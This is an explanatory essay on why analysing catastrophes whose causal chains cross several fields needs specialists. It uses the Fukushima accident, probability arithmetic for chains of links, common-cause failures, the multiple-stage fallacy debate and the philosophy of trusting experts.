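# Expert consultation in catastrophe analysis: why causal chains that cross fields need specialists

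## Catastrophes whose causes cross several fields

Catastrophe analysis is the study of how large disasters come about and how likely future ones are. Analysts usually break a disaster into steps and ask what caused each step or how probable it is. The steps often belong to different fields, so someone who understands one step well knows almost nothing about the next. The obvious remedy is to consult experts in each field, such as a seismologist about the earthquake and a doctor about the deaths. People disagree about how far to take this, because consulting specialists takes time and money, specialists are sometimes confidently wrong, and someone still has to combine their findings. The question comes up for plane crashes and reactor accidents, and also for disasters that haven't happened yet, including those that people fear from artificial intelligence.

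### The Fukushima accident as a chain

The accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant in Japan began with an earthquake on 11 March 2011, and many of its victims died on evacuation buses or in unfamiliar nursing homes. About 180 experts from 42 countries, in five working groups, contributed to *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015), the International Atomic Energy Agency's main report on the disaster.

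The first link in the causal chain, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake, falls within seismology. Japanese scientists had not thought an earthquake that large credible off the coast of Fukushima. They treated the Japan Trench, where one plate of the Earth's crust slides under another, as a source of frequent magnitude 8 earthquakes, and the local historical record gave no reason to expect worse. But similar plate boundaries had produced magnitude 9 earthquakes in Chile in 1960 and Alaska in 1964, shortly before the first Fukushima reactor got its construction licence. This complicates the case for consulting specialists, because the evidence was available to seismologists and the consensus among those in Japan was still against an earthquake of that size.

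Analysing the tsunami takes specialists who model waves and coasts. The plant's seawalls could stop a wave of 5.5 metres, but the largest wave ran up to 14 or 15 metres. A wave modeller knows how much the predicted height depends on where the model places the earthquake. The standard Japanese method assumed that no tsunami-generating earthquake would occur in the stretch of trench off the plant, and in 2009 the plant's operator, TEPCO, put the maximum height at 6.1 metres. Between 2007 and 2009 TEPCO also ran a trial calculation that placed a magnitude 8.3 earthquake there. That earthquake had roughly a tenth of the energy of the real one, but the calculation still gave a run-up of about 15 metres.

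The earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and the emergency diesel generators started. The tsunami then wrecked the seawater pumps that cooled most of them. Three generators were air-cooled and appeared undamaged, but the switchgear for two of these was in a flooded basement, so only the third, at Unit 6, kept supplying power. An electrical engineer would know to ask where the switchgear was, whereas an outsider would count three working generators. The flood also knocked out the batteries or their connections at Units 1, 2 and 4, so the operators of Units 1 and 2 could no longer read the pressure or water level in their reactors.

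After a reactor shuts down, radioactive decay keeps producing heat, and without cooling the fuel eventually melts. Unit 1 had an isolation condenser, a loop that condenses the reactor's steam in a tank of cold water and returns the condensed water to the reactor by gravity. The loop needs no pump, but a reactor engineer would know that some of its valves close by design when they lose battery-supplied control power. The operators had also just closed another valve, following their procedures, to stop the reactor cooling too fast. When they tried to restart the loop that evening, it did not work. The IAEA estimates that core damage occurred about four to five hours after the tsunami.

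The hot metal around the fuel reacted with water and gave off hydrogen. Explaining what happened next takes chemists and, less obviously, people who understand the ventilation. The plant's designers had filled the containment vessels around the reactors with nitrogen to keep hydrogen from burning there. The hydrogen instead leaked into the surrounding buildings, which had no such protection, and exploded at Units 1, 3 and 4. Unit 4's reactor held no fuel, so people suspected that the hydrogen there had come from overheated fuel in its storage pool. Later inspections showed that it had come from Unit 3 through a ventilation system that the two units shared.

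The last link in the causal chain was outside the plant. The accident forced more than 150,000 people to move, according to *Implications of the evacuation of hospitalized patients in a nuclear emergency*, and more than 50 hospital patients died during or soon after the evacuation from conditions such as kidney failure and hypothermia. These patients had not received excessive doses of radiation, but their medical care had stopped.

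Nomura, Gilmour and colleagues (2013), in *Mortality Risk amongst Nursing Home Residents Evacuated after the Fukushima Nuclear Accident*, examined the records of five nursing homes in Minamisoma, outside the compulsory evacuation zone. The death rate after the disaster was 2.68 times the rate before it. The first move was about twice as deadly as later ones, and the distance travelled made no measurable difference. In one home the death rate did not rise. Because every home had evacuated, the study could not separate the effect of the move from the shock of the earthquake.

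*Was the Risk from Nursing-Home Evacuation after the Fukushima Accident Higher than…* (Murakami, Ono and colleagues, 2015) compares evacuated homes with homes in the city of Soma that stayed put. It estimates that 191 residents lost about 11,000 person-days of life expectancy in total because of the hurried evacuation. If they had waited 90 days, until the receiving homes could be ready, radiation would have reduced the life expectancy of residents and staff by about 27 person-days in total. Even a dose of 100 millisieverts in the first year, the top of the international reference range for emergencies, would have reduced it by about 5,800. These estimates assume that the homes could have kept operating, which is doubtful because medicines were already short. But the gap is very large, and finding it required expertise in both epidemiology and geriatric care.

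Even the death toll takes specialist knowledge to interpret. The Reconstruction Agency's *東日本大震災における震災関連死の死者数* (2026), the Japanese government's count of "disaster-related deaths", lists 2,350 in Fukushima Prefecture by the end of 2025, of whom 2,112 were over 65. Iwate and Miyagi, two other prefectures on the same coast, have 1,404 between them. Fukushima's count includes deaths related to the earthquake and tsunami, though a reader could easily attribute all of them to the nuclear evacuation. Matsumoto, Sawano and colleagues (2026) explain in *Symposium on evacuation and shelter-in-place strategies in nuclear disasters* that the category is legal rather than medical. Local committees certify these deaths when bereaved families apply, without uniform standards and sometimes without any medical evaluation.

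### Links and interfaces

A *causal chain* is a series of events in which each makes the next possible or more likely, ending in the harm under study. A *link* is one step in the chain, and analysts judge it on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. For example, they ask whether the isolation condenser would fail with the site flooded and the control power gone, which is very different from asking whether it would fail on an ordinary day. An *interface* is the point where the result of one link becomes the starting condition of the next, often between two fields. A *specialist* is a person with trained, practical knowledge of the field to which a link belongs, so a reactor physicist is not a specialist for a link that concerns nursing homes.

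Real causal chains can branch and feed back on themselves. One wave disabled pumps, switchgear and batteries together. This is a *common-cause failure*, in which several safeguards fail for the same reason. Later events also made earlier problems worse. The explosion at Unit 1 damaged the seawater hoses and the power line that workers had finished connecting only minutes before, and the explosion at Unit 3 ruined the arrangements for relieving pressure in Unit 2.

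Some of the worst problems arose where fields met. Matsumoto and colleagues point out that Japan's criteria for choosing between evacuation and shelter are based on the radiation dose rate in the air, and leave out whether a hospital has the staff and supplies to keep caring for its patients. Even if a radiation specialist applies those criteria perfectly and a geriatrician knows exactly what a long bus journey does to a bedridden patient, nobody may weigh the risk from radiation against the risk from the journey.

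### Reconstructing a chain and estimating one

Investigators who reconstruct a causal chain after an accident have the advantage of knowing where it ended. Wreckage, logs and medical records rule out most possible explanations, and each specialist can work backwards from physical evidence. Some gaps still remain, and in 2015 the IAEA could not yet establish the position of every valve in the isolation condenser of Fukushima Daiichi's Unit 1.

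Someone who estimates the probability of a causal chain in advance must first think of that chain, out of an unlimited number of possible ones. They then need a probability for each link, given the links before it, and a way to combine those probabilities (usually multiplication, which has its own problems). The specialists also have less evidence to work from before the event. At Fukushima Daiichi, Unit 2 had a cooling system driven by the reactor's own steam and designed to run for at least four hours in an emergency. Before the accident, an engineer's estimate of ten hours would have seemed generous, but the system ran for about 68 hours without battery power or anyone operating it.

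From the early 1990s, TEPCO carried out probabilistic risk assessments, which break a possible accident into steps, estimate the probability of each and combine them. These assessments left out flooding, although the plant stood on a coast prone to tsunamis and, in 1991, a leaking pipe had sent water into the room that housed Unit 1's emergency power system. By 2009, some of the company's calculations included a 15-metre wave, and the plant had switchgear in basements that could flood, but the risk assessments did not cover the danger that such a wave posed to the switchgear.

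That connection was harder to make than it looks in hindsight. The failure was also not simply a lack of consultation, because TEPCO and the regulator were waiting for more expert advice. Both had concluded that the alarming wave height needed further study. TEPCO and other utilities asked the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to review the wave models, but TEPCO took no precautions in the meantime, and the review was still going on when the wave arrived.

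### Why global catastrophes span fields

Fukushima was a regional disaster. There is a good argument that global catastrophes have to cross several fields, and the scheme in *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) makes it clearest. The paper sorts scenarios that could kill a large part of humanity along three dimensions: the critical system that the threat pushes past its safe limits, the mechanism that spreads the harm around the world, and the failure to prevent or contain it. In its example, nobody has the means to deflect an asteroid, and dust from the impact spreads through the atmosphere and blocks sunlight for long enough to bring down the global food system. An astronomer's expertise covers the start of this sequence but very little of its effect on harvests.

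The way harm spreads is the main reason these catastrophes need specialists from several fields. A crop failure in one region is terrible, but it becomes a global catastrophe only if something carries the harm to most of humanity. The carrier is often a different kind of thing from the source. Biologists study viruses, for example, but not the airports that spread them. Understanding why prevention fails also requires psychology, law and political science. Avin and colleagues give the example of Fukushima, where the authorities that supervised Japan's nuclear industry were also responsible for promoting it. This dual role was also a cause of the accident, and someone who knew only about reactor engineering and tsunamis could miss it.

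They add that scientific disciplines do not map one-to-one onto critical systems, so even a single link may need more than one kind of expert. They propose an index of the disciplines to have "at the table" for each scenario, and a group of editors who know several domains and coordinate the contributions. This is a way of sorting scenarios, and they did not test whether including more disciplines leads to better judgements. The classification also gets unwieldy. A pandemic that begins with poor veterinary surveillance and one that begins with a laboratory accident occupy the same place in the first two dimensions, yet preventing them takes quite different people.

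The same scheme shows a weakness in studying risks one hazard at a time. Asteroid impacts, volcanic super-eruptions and nuclear wars start in different ways, but all three could dim the sun and cause mass starvation. Someone who studies only asteroids will think about deflection, but might think harder about producing food without sunlight after studying all three.

*Beyond Simple Existential Risk*, the script of a talk at an effective altruism conference in Rotterdam, takes this criticism further. The speaker distinguishes hazards from vulnerabilities, exposures and responses. In the speaker's example of a person with a peanut allergy, the peanut is the hazard, the allergy is the vulnerability, and being in the same room as the peanut is the exposure. Research that studies one hazard at a time concentrates on the hazard itself. The speaker then imagines a deadly pandemic that can spread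 only through international trade. Governments respond by cutting transport, which combines with climate change to cause famine. Neither the pandemic nor climate change would have caused collapse alone, so a virologist and a climate scientist, asked separately, could each truthfully say that their own hazard is not enough to cause it.

The speaker thinks that relying on one person's reasoning about such a connected world looks like "dangerous overconfidence", which favours wider consultation. But the speaker also doubts that anyone can trace well-defined chains to extinction, because the interactions may be unpredictable in principle. If so, consulting a specialist on every link would add detail to the analysis without making it sound. The speaker presents the talk as a conversation starter and concedes that one alternative, staying within limits known to be safe, makes it hard to set priorities.

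Modelling has not settled how much the interactions matter. *Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks in AI, climate, synthetic bio, and financial markets*, a Stanford University study, treats cascading risks as overlapping risks that form joint causal chains, and projects their economic effects over 50 years. The modelled world recovers from a single catastrophe within 25 years, but declines towards extinction when three to five occur together with a modest interaction effect. Because the interaction effect is an assumption of the model, the result shows how strongly the outcome depends on it without providing evidence of its actual size.

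I think the best reply on behalf of chains is that an interaction can be a link like any other.

The causal chain for a pandemic can include the step "governments cut transport, and food stops moving" if someone looks across the fields and thinks of it. Tracing a chain this way works less well for harms that build up slowly with no clear starting event, such as those some people expect from AI.

### Two versions of the claim

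The strong version of the case for consultation is that every link in a causal chain needs its own specialist. On this view, even a clever analyst is guessing when they judge a link outside their own field.

The weak version of the claim is that an analysis needs specialists where a link in the causal chain is both uncertain and decisive, and that it also needs someone responsible for checking that each specialist hands over what the next one needs. A link is uncertain if well-informed people could give very different answers about it, and decisive if the answer would change the overall estimate or what anyone ought to do. At Fukushima, the fact that a reactor core overheats without cooling was decisive but not uncertain, since it is in any textbook. Whether the wave would run up to 14 metres or 15 was uncertain, but it made no difference because the walls were built for 5.5. Whether a wave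 would overtop the walls at all was both uncertain and decisive. The person responsible for the handovers would check, for example, that the wave height reaches the people who decide where the switchgear goes.

The strong version is expensive, and specialists can still be wrong, as the seismologists' consensus about the Japan Trench shows. The weak version requires somebody to decide which links are uncertain and decisive, and an outsider may be unable to tell. A generalist who knows little about valves and switchgear would see a gravity-driven cooling loop as safe and three dry generators as three sources of power, and would not think to question either. If such mistakes are common, the weak version becomes more like the strong one, because a specialist should at least look briefly at each link before anyone decides to skip it.

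## How errors in single links combine along a chain

An error in judging one link carries through to the estimate for the whole causal chain. Its effect depends on its size and on whether errors about other links cancel it or add to it. The arithmetic is simple, and it helps show which links need a specialist.

### Multiplying conditional probabilities

Analysts get the probability of a whole chain from the chain rule, a standard result in probability theory. For a chain of three links, A, B and C, it reads:

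P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

The vertical bar means "given that", so the last factor is the probability of C if A and B have already happened. Each further link adds one more factor.

The rule is exact, but it is easy to put the wrong numbers into it. Suppose one large earthquake in ten cuts a power plant off from the grid. The plant's backup generators fail 1 time in 100 in routine tests, but half the time after a large earthquake. The chance of losing all power in a large earthquake is then 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%. Someone who uses the figure from the routine tests gets 0.1%, which is 50 times too low.

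Modest errors also compound when they are all in the same direction. If a chain has six links, each with a true probability of 0.5 given the earlier ones, the probability of the whole chain is 0.5^6, or about 0.016. An analyst who estimates every link at 0.7 gets 0.118, about 7.5 times too high. One who estimates every link at 0.3 gets 0.0007, about 21 times too low. Few people would object to 0.7 or 0.3 for any single link, yet the two results differ by a factor of more than 160. The low estimates produce the larger error because the errors multiply as ratios, and 0.5 is 1.67 times 0.3, while 0.7 is only 1.4 times 0.5.

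### Independent and shared errors

Real errors don't all go in the same direction, so it helps to ask how wrong the estimate for the whole chain is likely to be when each link is uncertain. Suppose an analyst puts a link at 1 in 100 and is fairly sure the truth lies within a factor of 2 of that, between 1 in 200 and 1 in 50. Risk analysts often describe such uncertainty with a log-normal distribution, which is a bell curve drawn over the logarithm of a quantity. *Uncertainty Estimation Cheat Sheet for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a NASA paper by Britton, Al Hassan and Ring, defines the "error factor" of such a distribution as its 95th percentile divided by its median. With an error factor of 2, there is a 90% chance the truth lies within a factor of 2 of the median.

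When probabilities multiply, their logarithms add. If the errors are independent, some will be too high and others too low, and the squares of their logarithmic sizes add up. The uncertainty of the total is therefore

total factor = exp √[(ln f₁)² + (ln f₂)² + … + (ln fₙ)²]

where each f is the factor for one link. Six links with a factor of 2 each give 2 to the power √6, or about 5.5. Slob (1994), in *Uncertainty Analysis in Multiplicative Models*, gives formulas of this kind as a quick substitute for computer simulation.

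If the errors are fully shared, so that an analyst who overestimates one link overestimates every link by the same factor, the errors multiply and none cancel. Overestimating each of six links by a factor of 2 makes the estimate for the whole chain 64 times too high.

These formulas work only for small probabilities. A link estimated at 0.01 can be off by a factor of 2 in either direction, but a link at 0.7 can't, because doubling 0.7 gives more than 1. For links that are more likely than not, analysts have to use distributions that stop at 1 and usually do the calculation by computer.

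Shared error also raises the average estimate. Suppose a plant has two valves of the same type, and the only data on them make failure rates of 1 in 100 and 3 in 100 equally likely. The average rate is 2 in 100, and multiplying the averages gives a 4 in 10,000 chance that both valves fail. But both valves have the same true rate, so the correct average is halfway between 1 in 10,000 and 9 in 10,000, which is 5 in 10,000. With six such valves, multiplying the averages gives an answer nearly six times too low.

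Nuclear analysts call this the state-of-knowledge correlation. According to guidance from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, ignoring it leads analysts to underestimate both the average risk and the uncertainty around it. It can also make a combination of failures seem so rare that analysts drop it from the model. To account for the correlation, analysts group the components whose failure rates are estimated from the same data. They then run the model many times with different possible failure rates, using the same rate for every component in a group in each run.

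The best arithmetical argument for consulting several people is that a single analyst who judges six links brings the same temperament to all of them, so the errors are related. Someone who expects institutions to cope, for example, will probably underestimate the probability of every link that depends on an institution failing. Six people with unrelated errors could reduce the total uncertainty from a factor of 64 towards 5.5, even if none of them were more accurate than the single analyst on any one link. But people from different fields can share errors. Before Fukushima, seismologists and wave modellers in Japan both assumed that no very large earthquake would occur off the coast near the plant, so consulting both groups gave less protection than it seemed to.

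### Where a specialist helps most

The links in a chain are rarely all equally uncertain. Suppose five links are each uncertain by a factor of 1.5 and a sixth by a factor of 10. If the errors are independent, the whole chain is uncertain by a factor of about 12, and nearly all of that comes from the sixth link. The table compares two ways of improving the estimate.

| What the analysts know | Total factor if errors are independent | Total factor if errors are fully shared |
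|---|---|---|
| Five links to a factor of 1.5, one to a factor of 10 | about 12 | about 76 |
| The wide link improved to a factor of 2 | about 3 | about 15 |
| The other five known perfectly | 10 | 10 |

If the errors are independent, one good specialist on the most uncertain link reduces the chain's error factor from 12 to about 3, while five specialists with perfect knowledge of the other links reduce it only to 10. This counts against the strong version of the claim, that every link needs its own specialist, because most of that effort would go to links where it barely changes the result.

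The column for shared errors gives more support to the strong version. If one person judged all six links and erred in the same direction on each, the five modest errors would multiply to a factor of 7.6, and removing them would help more than improving the wide link. But that comparison assumes that the improved link still has the generalist's bias. An outside specialist would more likely make an unrelated error, and the total error would then be a factor of about 8.5, slightly less than would remain with perfect knowledge of the other five links. Most of that remaining uncertainty would come from the generalist's bias on those five. A second generalist with a different outlook might correct much of that bias, and would cost far less than five specialists.

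These calculations assume that the specialist's stated uncertainty is accurate. According to Britton and colleagues, experts who are asked for the 5th and 95th percentiles of an unknown quantity tend to give something closer to the 25th and 75th, especially for rare events, so a range meant to have a 90% chance of containing the true value has only about a 50% chance. On a log-normal distribution, a specialist who makes that mistake and reports an uncertainty factor of 2 should have reported about 5.4. In the example with independent errors, the total would then be about 7 instead of 3. That is still well below 12, so the specialist was worth consulting, but reduced the uncertainty much less than the stated range implied.

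The person who multiplies the numbers can also misinterpret a specialist's estimate. Britton and colleagues take a reported rate of 50 failures per million hours and apply an error factor of 9. Because a log-normal distribution has a long tail of high values, the mean is 122 if the 50 is the median, and 727 if it is the single most likely value. Engineers are used to the ordinary bell curve, where the mean, median and most likely value are the same, so they may see no reason to specify which one they mean. Britton and colleagues recommend treating such a number as the median unless there is a reason not to, and showing the specialists the resulting curve.

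The other difficulty is identifying the most uncertain link. The formula works only if the uncertainty assigned to each link is realistic, and a generalist who assumed Fukushima's cooling loop was safe might have given it an uncertainty factor of only 1.5. The arithmetic supports spending most of the effort on one or two links, but only after specialists have briefly checked the rest, because underestimating the uncertainty of a single link can ruin the whole estimate.

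### Safeguards that fail for the same reason

Engineers often protect against a failure by installing a duplicate. Suppose a plant has two pumps, either of which can do the job, and each fails 1 time in 100 when operators need it. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together 1 time in 10,000. Rausand, in *Risk Assessment*, writes the probability of a joint failure as the probability that one item fails multiplied by the probability that the other fails given that the first has. This is the chain rule again, and the second factor equals the second item's ordinary failure rate only if the items are independent.

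Pumps of the same make in the same room are seldom independent. The beta-factor model is the simplest way to allow for common-cause failure. It splits each pump's failures into those that are its own and those that come from a cause that disables both pumps, and the Greek letter β stands for the shared fraction. If a tenth of failures share a cause, each pump has a probability of 0.009 of failing on its own, and there is a probability of 0.001 that something takes out both. The probability of losing both pumps is then

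0.001 + 0.009² = 0.00108

This is about 11 times the figure for independent failures, and the shared cause accounts for more than 90% of it. If one pump has failed, the chance that the other has failed too is about 11%, compared with 1% if the failures were independent.

The usual safety measures, adding backups and making each part more reliable, do little about a shared cause. In this model, adding a third identical pump would leave the probability of losing all of them at about 1 in 1,000, whereas three fully independent pumps would all fail only 1 time in a million. Halving each pump's independent failures would reduce the probability of losing both pumps by only about 6%. Putting the pumps in different rooms or having different crews maintain them would help much more.

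A specialist could study one pump for years, correctly report that it fails 1 time in 100, and still miss this problem. To find the fraction of failures that share a cause, someone has to compare where the two pumps stand, who services them and what they both depend on.

Even organisations that look for shared causes of failure tend to look within one system at a time. The NRC's *Common Cause Component Modeling and Treatment of Cross-Unit Common-Cause Failures* notes that similar components in different systems can share a manufacturer, design, maintenance routine or environment. But most of the regulator's own reactor models group only components that do the same job within one system, because the failure records follow that pattern and larger groups would be unmanageable. The regulator calls the omission of shared causes across systems "nonconservative", meaning it can make a plant look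 safer than it is.

In 1998, for example, the packing failed in both the electric and the steam-driven emergency feedwater pumps at one US reactor. Having two kinds of pump was meant to protect against a shared failure, but both used the same packing. The NRC still recommends against modelling such shared parts explicitly, because there are so few cases that the uncertainty in the results would outweigh their usefulness. It asks analysts to treat the possibility of a shared failure as an uncertainty instead.

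Analysts can also overcorrect. The models for another US site placed its five diesel generators in seven overlapping groups and so could count the same shared failure more than once.

When analysts can name a shared cause, such as a flood, they normally model it as a separate event and trace what it would disable. The beta factor covers shared causes that nobody has listed. It is easy to confuse with the state-of-knowledge correlation, in which the valves may fail independently but the analyst's ignorance applies to all of them. The NRC tells analysts to correct for both, since correcting for one does not correct for the other.

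### Several routes to the same harm

The chain rule gives the probability of one route to a disaster, and there may be others. If three independent routes each have a probability of 0.2, the chance that none happens is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, so the chance that at least one happens is about 0.49. An analyst who traced only one route, even perfectly, would report 0.2, which is less than half the actual probability of disaster.

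The total probability is 0.6 if no two of the routes can happen together, but only 0.2 if all three happen in exactly the same circumstances. So an analyst who knows each route well still needs to know whether the same conditions would lead to all of them.

Better knowledge of the routes already on the list doesn't make up for a missing one. At Fukushima, even a perfect study of Unit 4's fuel storage pool would have missed the hydrogen from Unit 3. A specialist can identify other ways a step could happen, as well as estimate the probability of the one already in the analysis.

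### Why a detailed story seems likely

Adding a step to a story can only lower its probability or leave it unchanged, because the new step has to happen as well as everything else. People often judge the longer story more probable, an error that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named the conjunction fallacy in 1983. In their best-known experiment, they described a woman called Linda as outspoken and concerned with social justice. Most people thought she was more likely to be a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, even though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

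Tversky and Kahneman found the same effect among professional forecasters. One group judged the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another group judged the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then suspend relations. The second group gave the higher figure, although an invasion of Poland was only one of many events that could lead to a suspension. The invasion made the suspension easier to imagine by providing a reason for it.

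This is a risk for anyone who writes up a causal chain, and consulting specialists may increase it. Six specialists can supply six convincing details, and a reader may then find the scenario more likely than a vague warning. The usual protection is to split the scenario into links, estimate the probability of each and multiply. But this procedure may have the opposite bias and make the scenario seem too unlikely.

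### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* that people can make almost anything look improbable by listing the stages it has to pass through, giving each a moderate probability and multiplying. His main example is an August 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump about a 50% chance at each, which is the same calculation as for the six links at 0.5 above. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. His chance of passing the other two was 25% by Silver's estimates and 74% on prediction markets. Trump went on to win the nomination.

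Yudkowsky gives three reasons why such estimates come out too low. First, people forget to make the later probabilities conditional on the earlier stages, or don't adjust them enough. A candidate who has unexpectedly survived four stages is probably stronger than the forecaster thought, but it is hard to account for this fully when the success is only imagined. Second, people overlook alternative routes, so a stage on the list may not be necessary. Third, they avoid extreme probabilities, so every extra stage lowers the product even when it is almost certain, and a sceptic who wants a low answer can get one by adding stages.

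The Trump example is weaker evidence than it looks. If Silver had given the last two stages a combined 74%, as the markets did, and left the first four at 50% each, his estimate would have risen only from 1.6% to 4.6%. The correction becomes large only if the earlier stages needed it too. With 50% for the first stage and 86% for each of the other five, roughly the average that the markets implied for the last two, the estimate would have been about 24%. Nobody can tell from one nomination whether 2%, 5% or 24% was the best forecast in August 2015. The market prices in March also reflected how much Trump had won the earlier contests by, whereas Silver would have had to average over narrow and crushing victories. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a more cautious account of the same argument, concedes that a low early estimate might not have been wrong. It says the mistake was probably in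 what Silver's numbers implied about the last two stages once Trump had passed the others.

Yudkowsky's other target was Jeff Kaufman, who had estimated the chance that cryonics would work for him. Cryonics is freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. Yudkowsky called the estimate "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016) that his probabilities were already conditional, as a footnote had explained. For example, his figure for the cryonics organisation going out of business assumed that society had not collapsed. He saw only one serious route to revival, and he gave the main alternative, repairing the frozen body itself, less than a 0.1% chance. He had not wanted a low answer either, since he had decided in advance how high the estimate would have to be for him to sign up.

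Kaufman conceded part of the argument. In his first version, the entries for something "other" going wrong added up to a 75% chance of failure, which he later thought far too high. He also agreed that it is very hard to imagine a string of surprising successes and reason as if they had happened. One reader of Yudkowsky's post gave an example. If a frozen person had stayed safely frozen long enough to be revived, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also make many of the later steps easier. Reasoning this way through some thirty steps, each conditional on all the earlier ones, is daunting even for someone who knows they should.

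jefftk defends splitting an estimate into steps with the example of businesses that predict how many visitors to a website will buy something. They estimate the share who get through each step and multiply, which in his experience works much better than guessing the final share. Another commenter, who had taken part in a forecasting tournament, recalled that the top forecasters there used the method all the time. Both replies show that splitting can work. However, a business can measure how many visitors drop out at each step, while nobody has measured how often the middle links of a global catastrophe occur. The tournament is closer to the problem, but one person's recollection is weak evidence.

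Yudkowsky's point about moderate probabilities holds for chains of likely steps. Ten steps with a true probability of 0.95 each give about 0.6, and someone who cautiously rates each at 0.8 gets 0.11. But the same caution raises the answer when the steps are unlikely. Three steps with a true probability of 0.01 each give one in a million, and someone who rates each at 0.1 gets one in a thousand. Many catastrophe scenarios contain both kinds of step, so the direction of the error isn't known in advance. Listing extra stages can lower an estimate, and someone who wants a high one can instead list twenty routes to disaster, give each a modest 5% and get 64%.

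Yudkowsky goes too far in concluding that people should not use this style of reasoning at all. The chain rule is a theorem, so the fault must lie in the numbers or in the list of stages. Someone who gives one overall probability can make the same mistakes, and nobody else can see where. His warning about conditions still holds after the replies, and it matters for any long chain of surprising events, such as the one in the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's six-premise argument about AI taking power from humans.

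An analyst can quickly check the result by estimating the whole chain without splitting it and investigating if the two answers are far apart. Another quick check is to merge neighbouring steps, since a sound estimate shouldn't change much when six steps become three. In a later version of his estimate, Kaufman left out the steps he thought very likely to succeed, so that they didn't lower the result just by being listed.

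Specialists can help overcome the reluctance to assign extreme probabilities, because they sometimes have good grounds for doing so. A reactor engineer can put the chance that an uncooled core overheats very close to 1, where a careful outsider might say 0.9. But the analyst still has to tell specialists which earlier steps in the chain to assume, or they will probably estimate the probability under normal conditions.

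## What specialists know that outsiders do not, and where they are no better

An analyst who accepts a reactor engineer's estimate for one link in a causal chain usually can't check the reasoning behind it. Philosophers have asked whether it is still rational to accept the estimate, and how to choose between experts who disagree. Psychologists have tested how accurate experts are, and their work suggests that specialists are much better than outsiders at some parts of analysing a causal chain and little or no better at others.

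### Trusting reasons that one can't check

In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) argues that a layperson can rationally hold a belief if they have good reason to think that an expert has good reasons for it. He thinks this holds even if the layperson has not done the research behind the belief, could not do it, cannot judge the evidence and may not even understand it. Someone who insisted on checking everything would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs, because nobody has time to master every field. Hardwig concludes that being rational sometimes means declining to think for oneself.

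Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors. The team spent about 50 person-years on equipment and perhaps another 50 collecting data. Five groups in different places then searched the pictures for events of interest and found 47. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper. All 99 were experimentalists, so none could have made the changes to theory that the result might require.

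Hardwig then describes a pattern much like the analysis of a causal chain. One person knows m and another knows n. A third takes m on trust and knows that o follows from it. A fourth takes n and o on trust and knows that together they imply p. Nobody holds all the reasons for p, and Hardwig suggests that perhaps only the group as a whole knows p. Fukushima needed someone like Hardwig's fourth person to connect the wave calculations with the switchgear in the basement. Making that connection also takes knowledge, but of a different kind from knowledge of waves or switchgear.

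The argument works only if each chain of people trusting one another ends with someone who has the evidence. For some causal links, such as the one from a worldwide crop failure to the collapse of governments, there may be no such person. Hardwig also accepts that a layperson may have to suspend judgement when experts disagree, which is little help to an analyst who needs a number for each link to multiply together.

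### Judging outside one's field

Experts are laypeople outside their own field, but they sometimes act as if they were experts there too. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2018) uses the title phrase to describe people who are competent in one field passing judgement in another where they are not. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, who won a Nobel Prize for chemistry and later insisted that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Ballantyne defines an expert as someone who has both enough of a field's evidence and the skills to interpret it. Pauling's success in chemistry did not guarantee that he had either in medicine.

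Some questions belong to several fields, and Ballantyne calls these "hybridized". His example is what caused the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous, which palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all study. The probability of a whole causal chain is usually such a question, so a specialist who answers it is trespassing on other fields, just as a generalist is. A virologist can judge how a virus spreads, but the chance that a pandemic will bring down civilisation also depends on food supplies and public order.

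The research that Ballantyne reviews gives limited support to the claim that good reasoning works in any field. In one study, the psychologist Samuel Wineburg asked historians and secondary-school pupils to explain events at the Battle of Lexington, in 1775, from documents that contradicted each other. Specialists in American history did better than other historians, but the historians as a group did better than the pupils. In another study, children in Brazil did sums correctly while selling food in the street and then failed at similar sums on paper. Skills seem to carry over best between similar tasks, and people are bad at noticing when their own skills have not carried over. A generalist who analyses catastrophes for a living probably does better than a novice and worse than a specialist, as the historians from other specialisms did.

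Specialists can avoid trespassing on other fields by answering conditionally. Ballantyne notes in a footnote that an expert can say what would follow if another field established some fact, without claiming to know that fact. The chain rule requires answers in this form, so it splits a question that nobody is qualified to answer into several that individual specialists may be able to answer.

Ballantyne suspects that most important questions can't be answered without trespassing, so he suggests that people never do it alone. They can at least test their answer on a colleague from the other field. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, think that people with relevant skills and evidence can justify trespassing more often than most philosophers allow, but only if they also have a good sense of how and to whom to defer. Knowing this is probably the most important qualification for someone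 who assembles a causal chain.

### Knowledge that experts can't put into words

Some of what specialists know is *tacit knowledge*, which they use without being able to state it. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes a study of nurses in a newborn intensive care unit. The nurses could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers identified the signs the nurses were using by discussing particular cases with them in detail. Some of these signs had not yet appeared in the medical or nursing literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. In a follow-up study, researchers confirmed the findings with nurses at a different hospital and turned them into a training programme.

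An outsider who had read a lot about infections in adults would have misread those few signs. An outsider might also have dismissed the nurses' judgement as guesswork because they couldn't defend it. But interviews about remembered cases are a poor way to find out how often the nurses raised false alarms. After the interviews, nurses new to the ward could learn much of this knowledge in a course. For a link that depends on tacit knowledge, an analyst may therefore need one long, careful interview with a specialist, since a short questionnaire would probably miss what matters.

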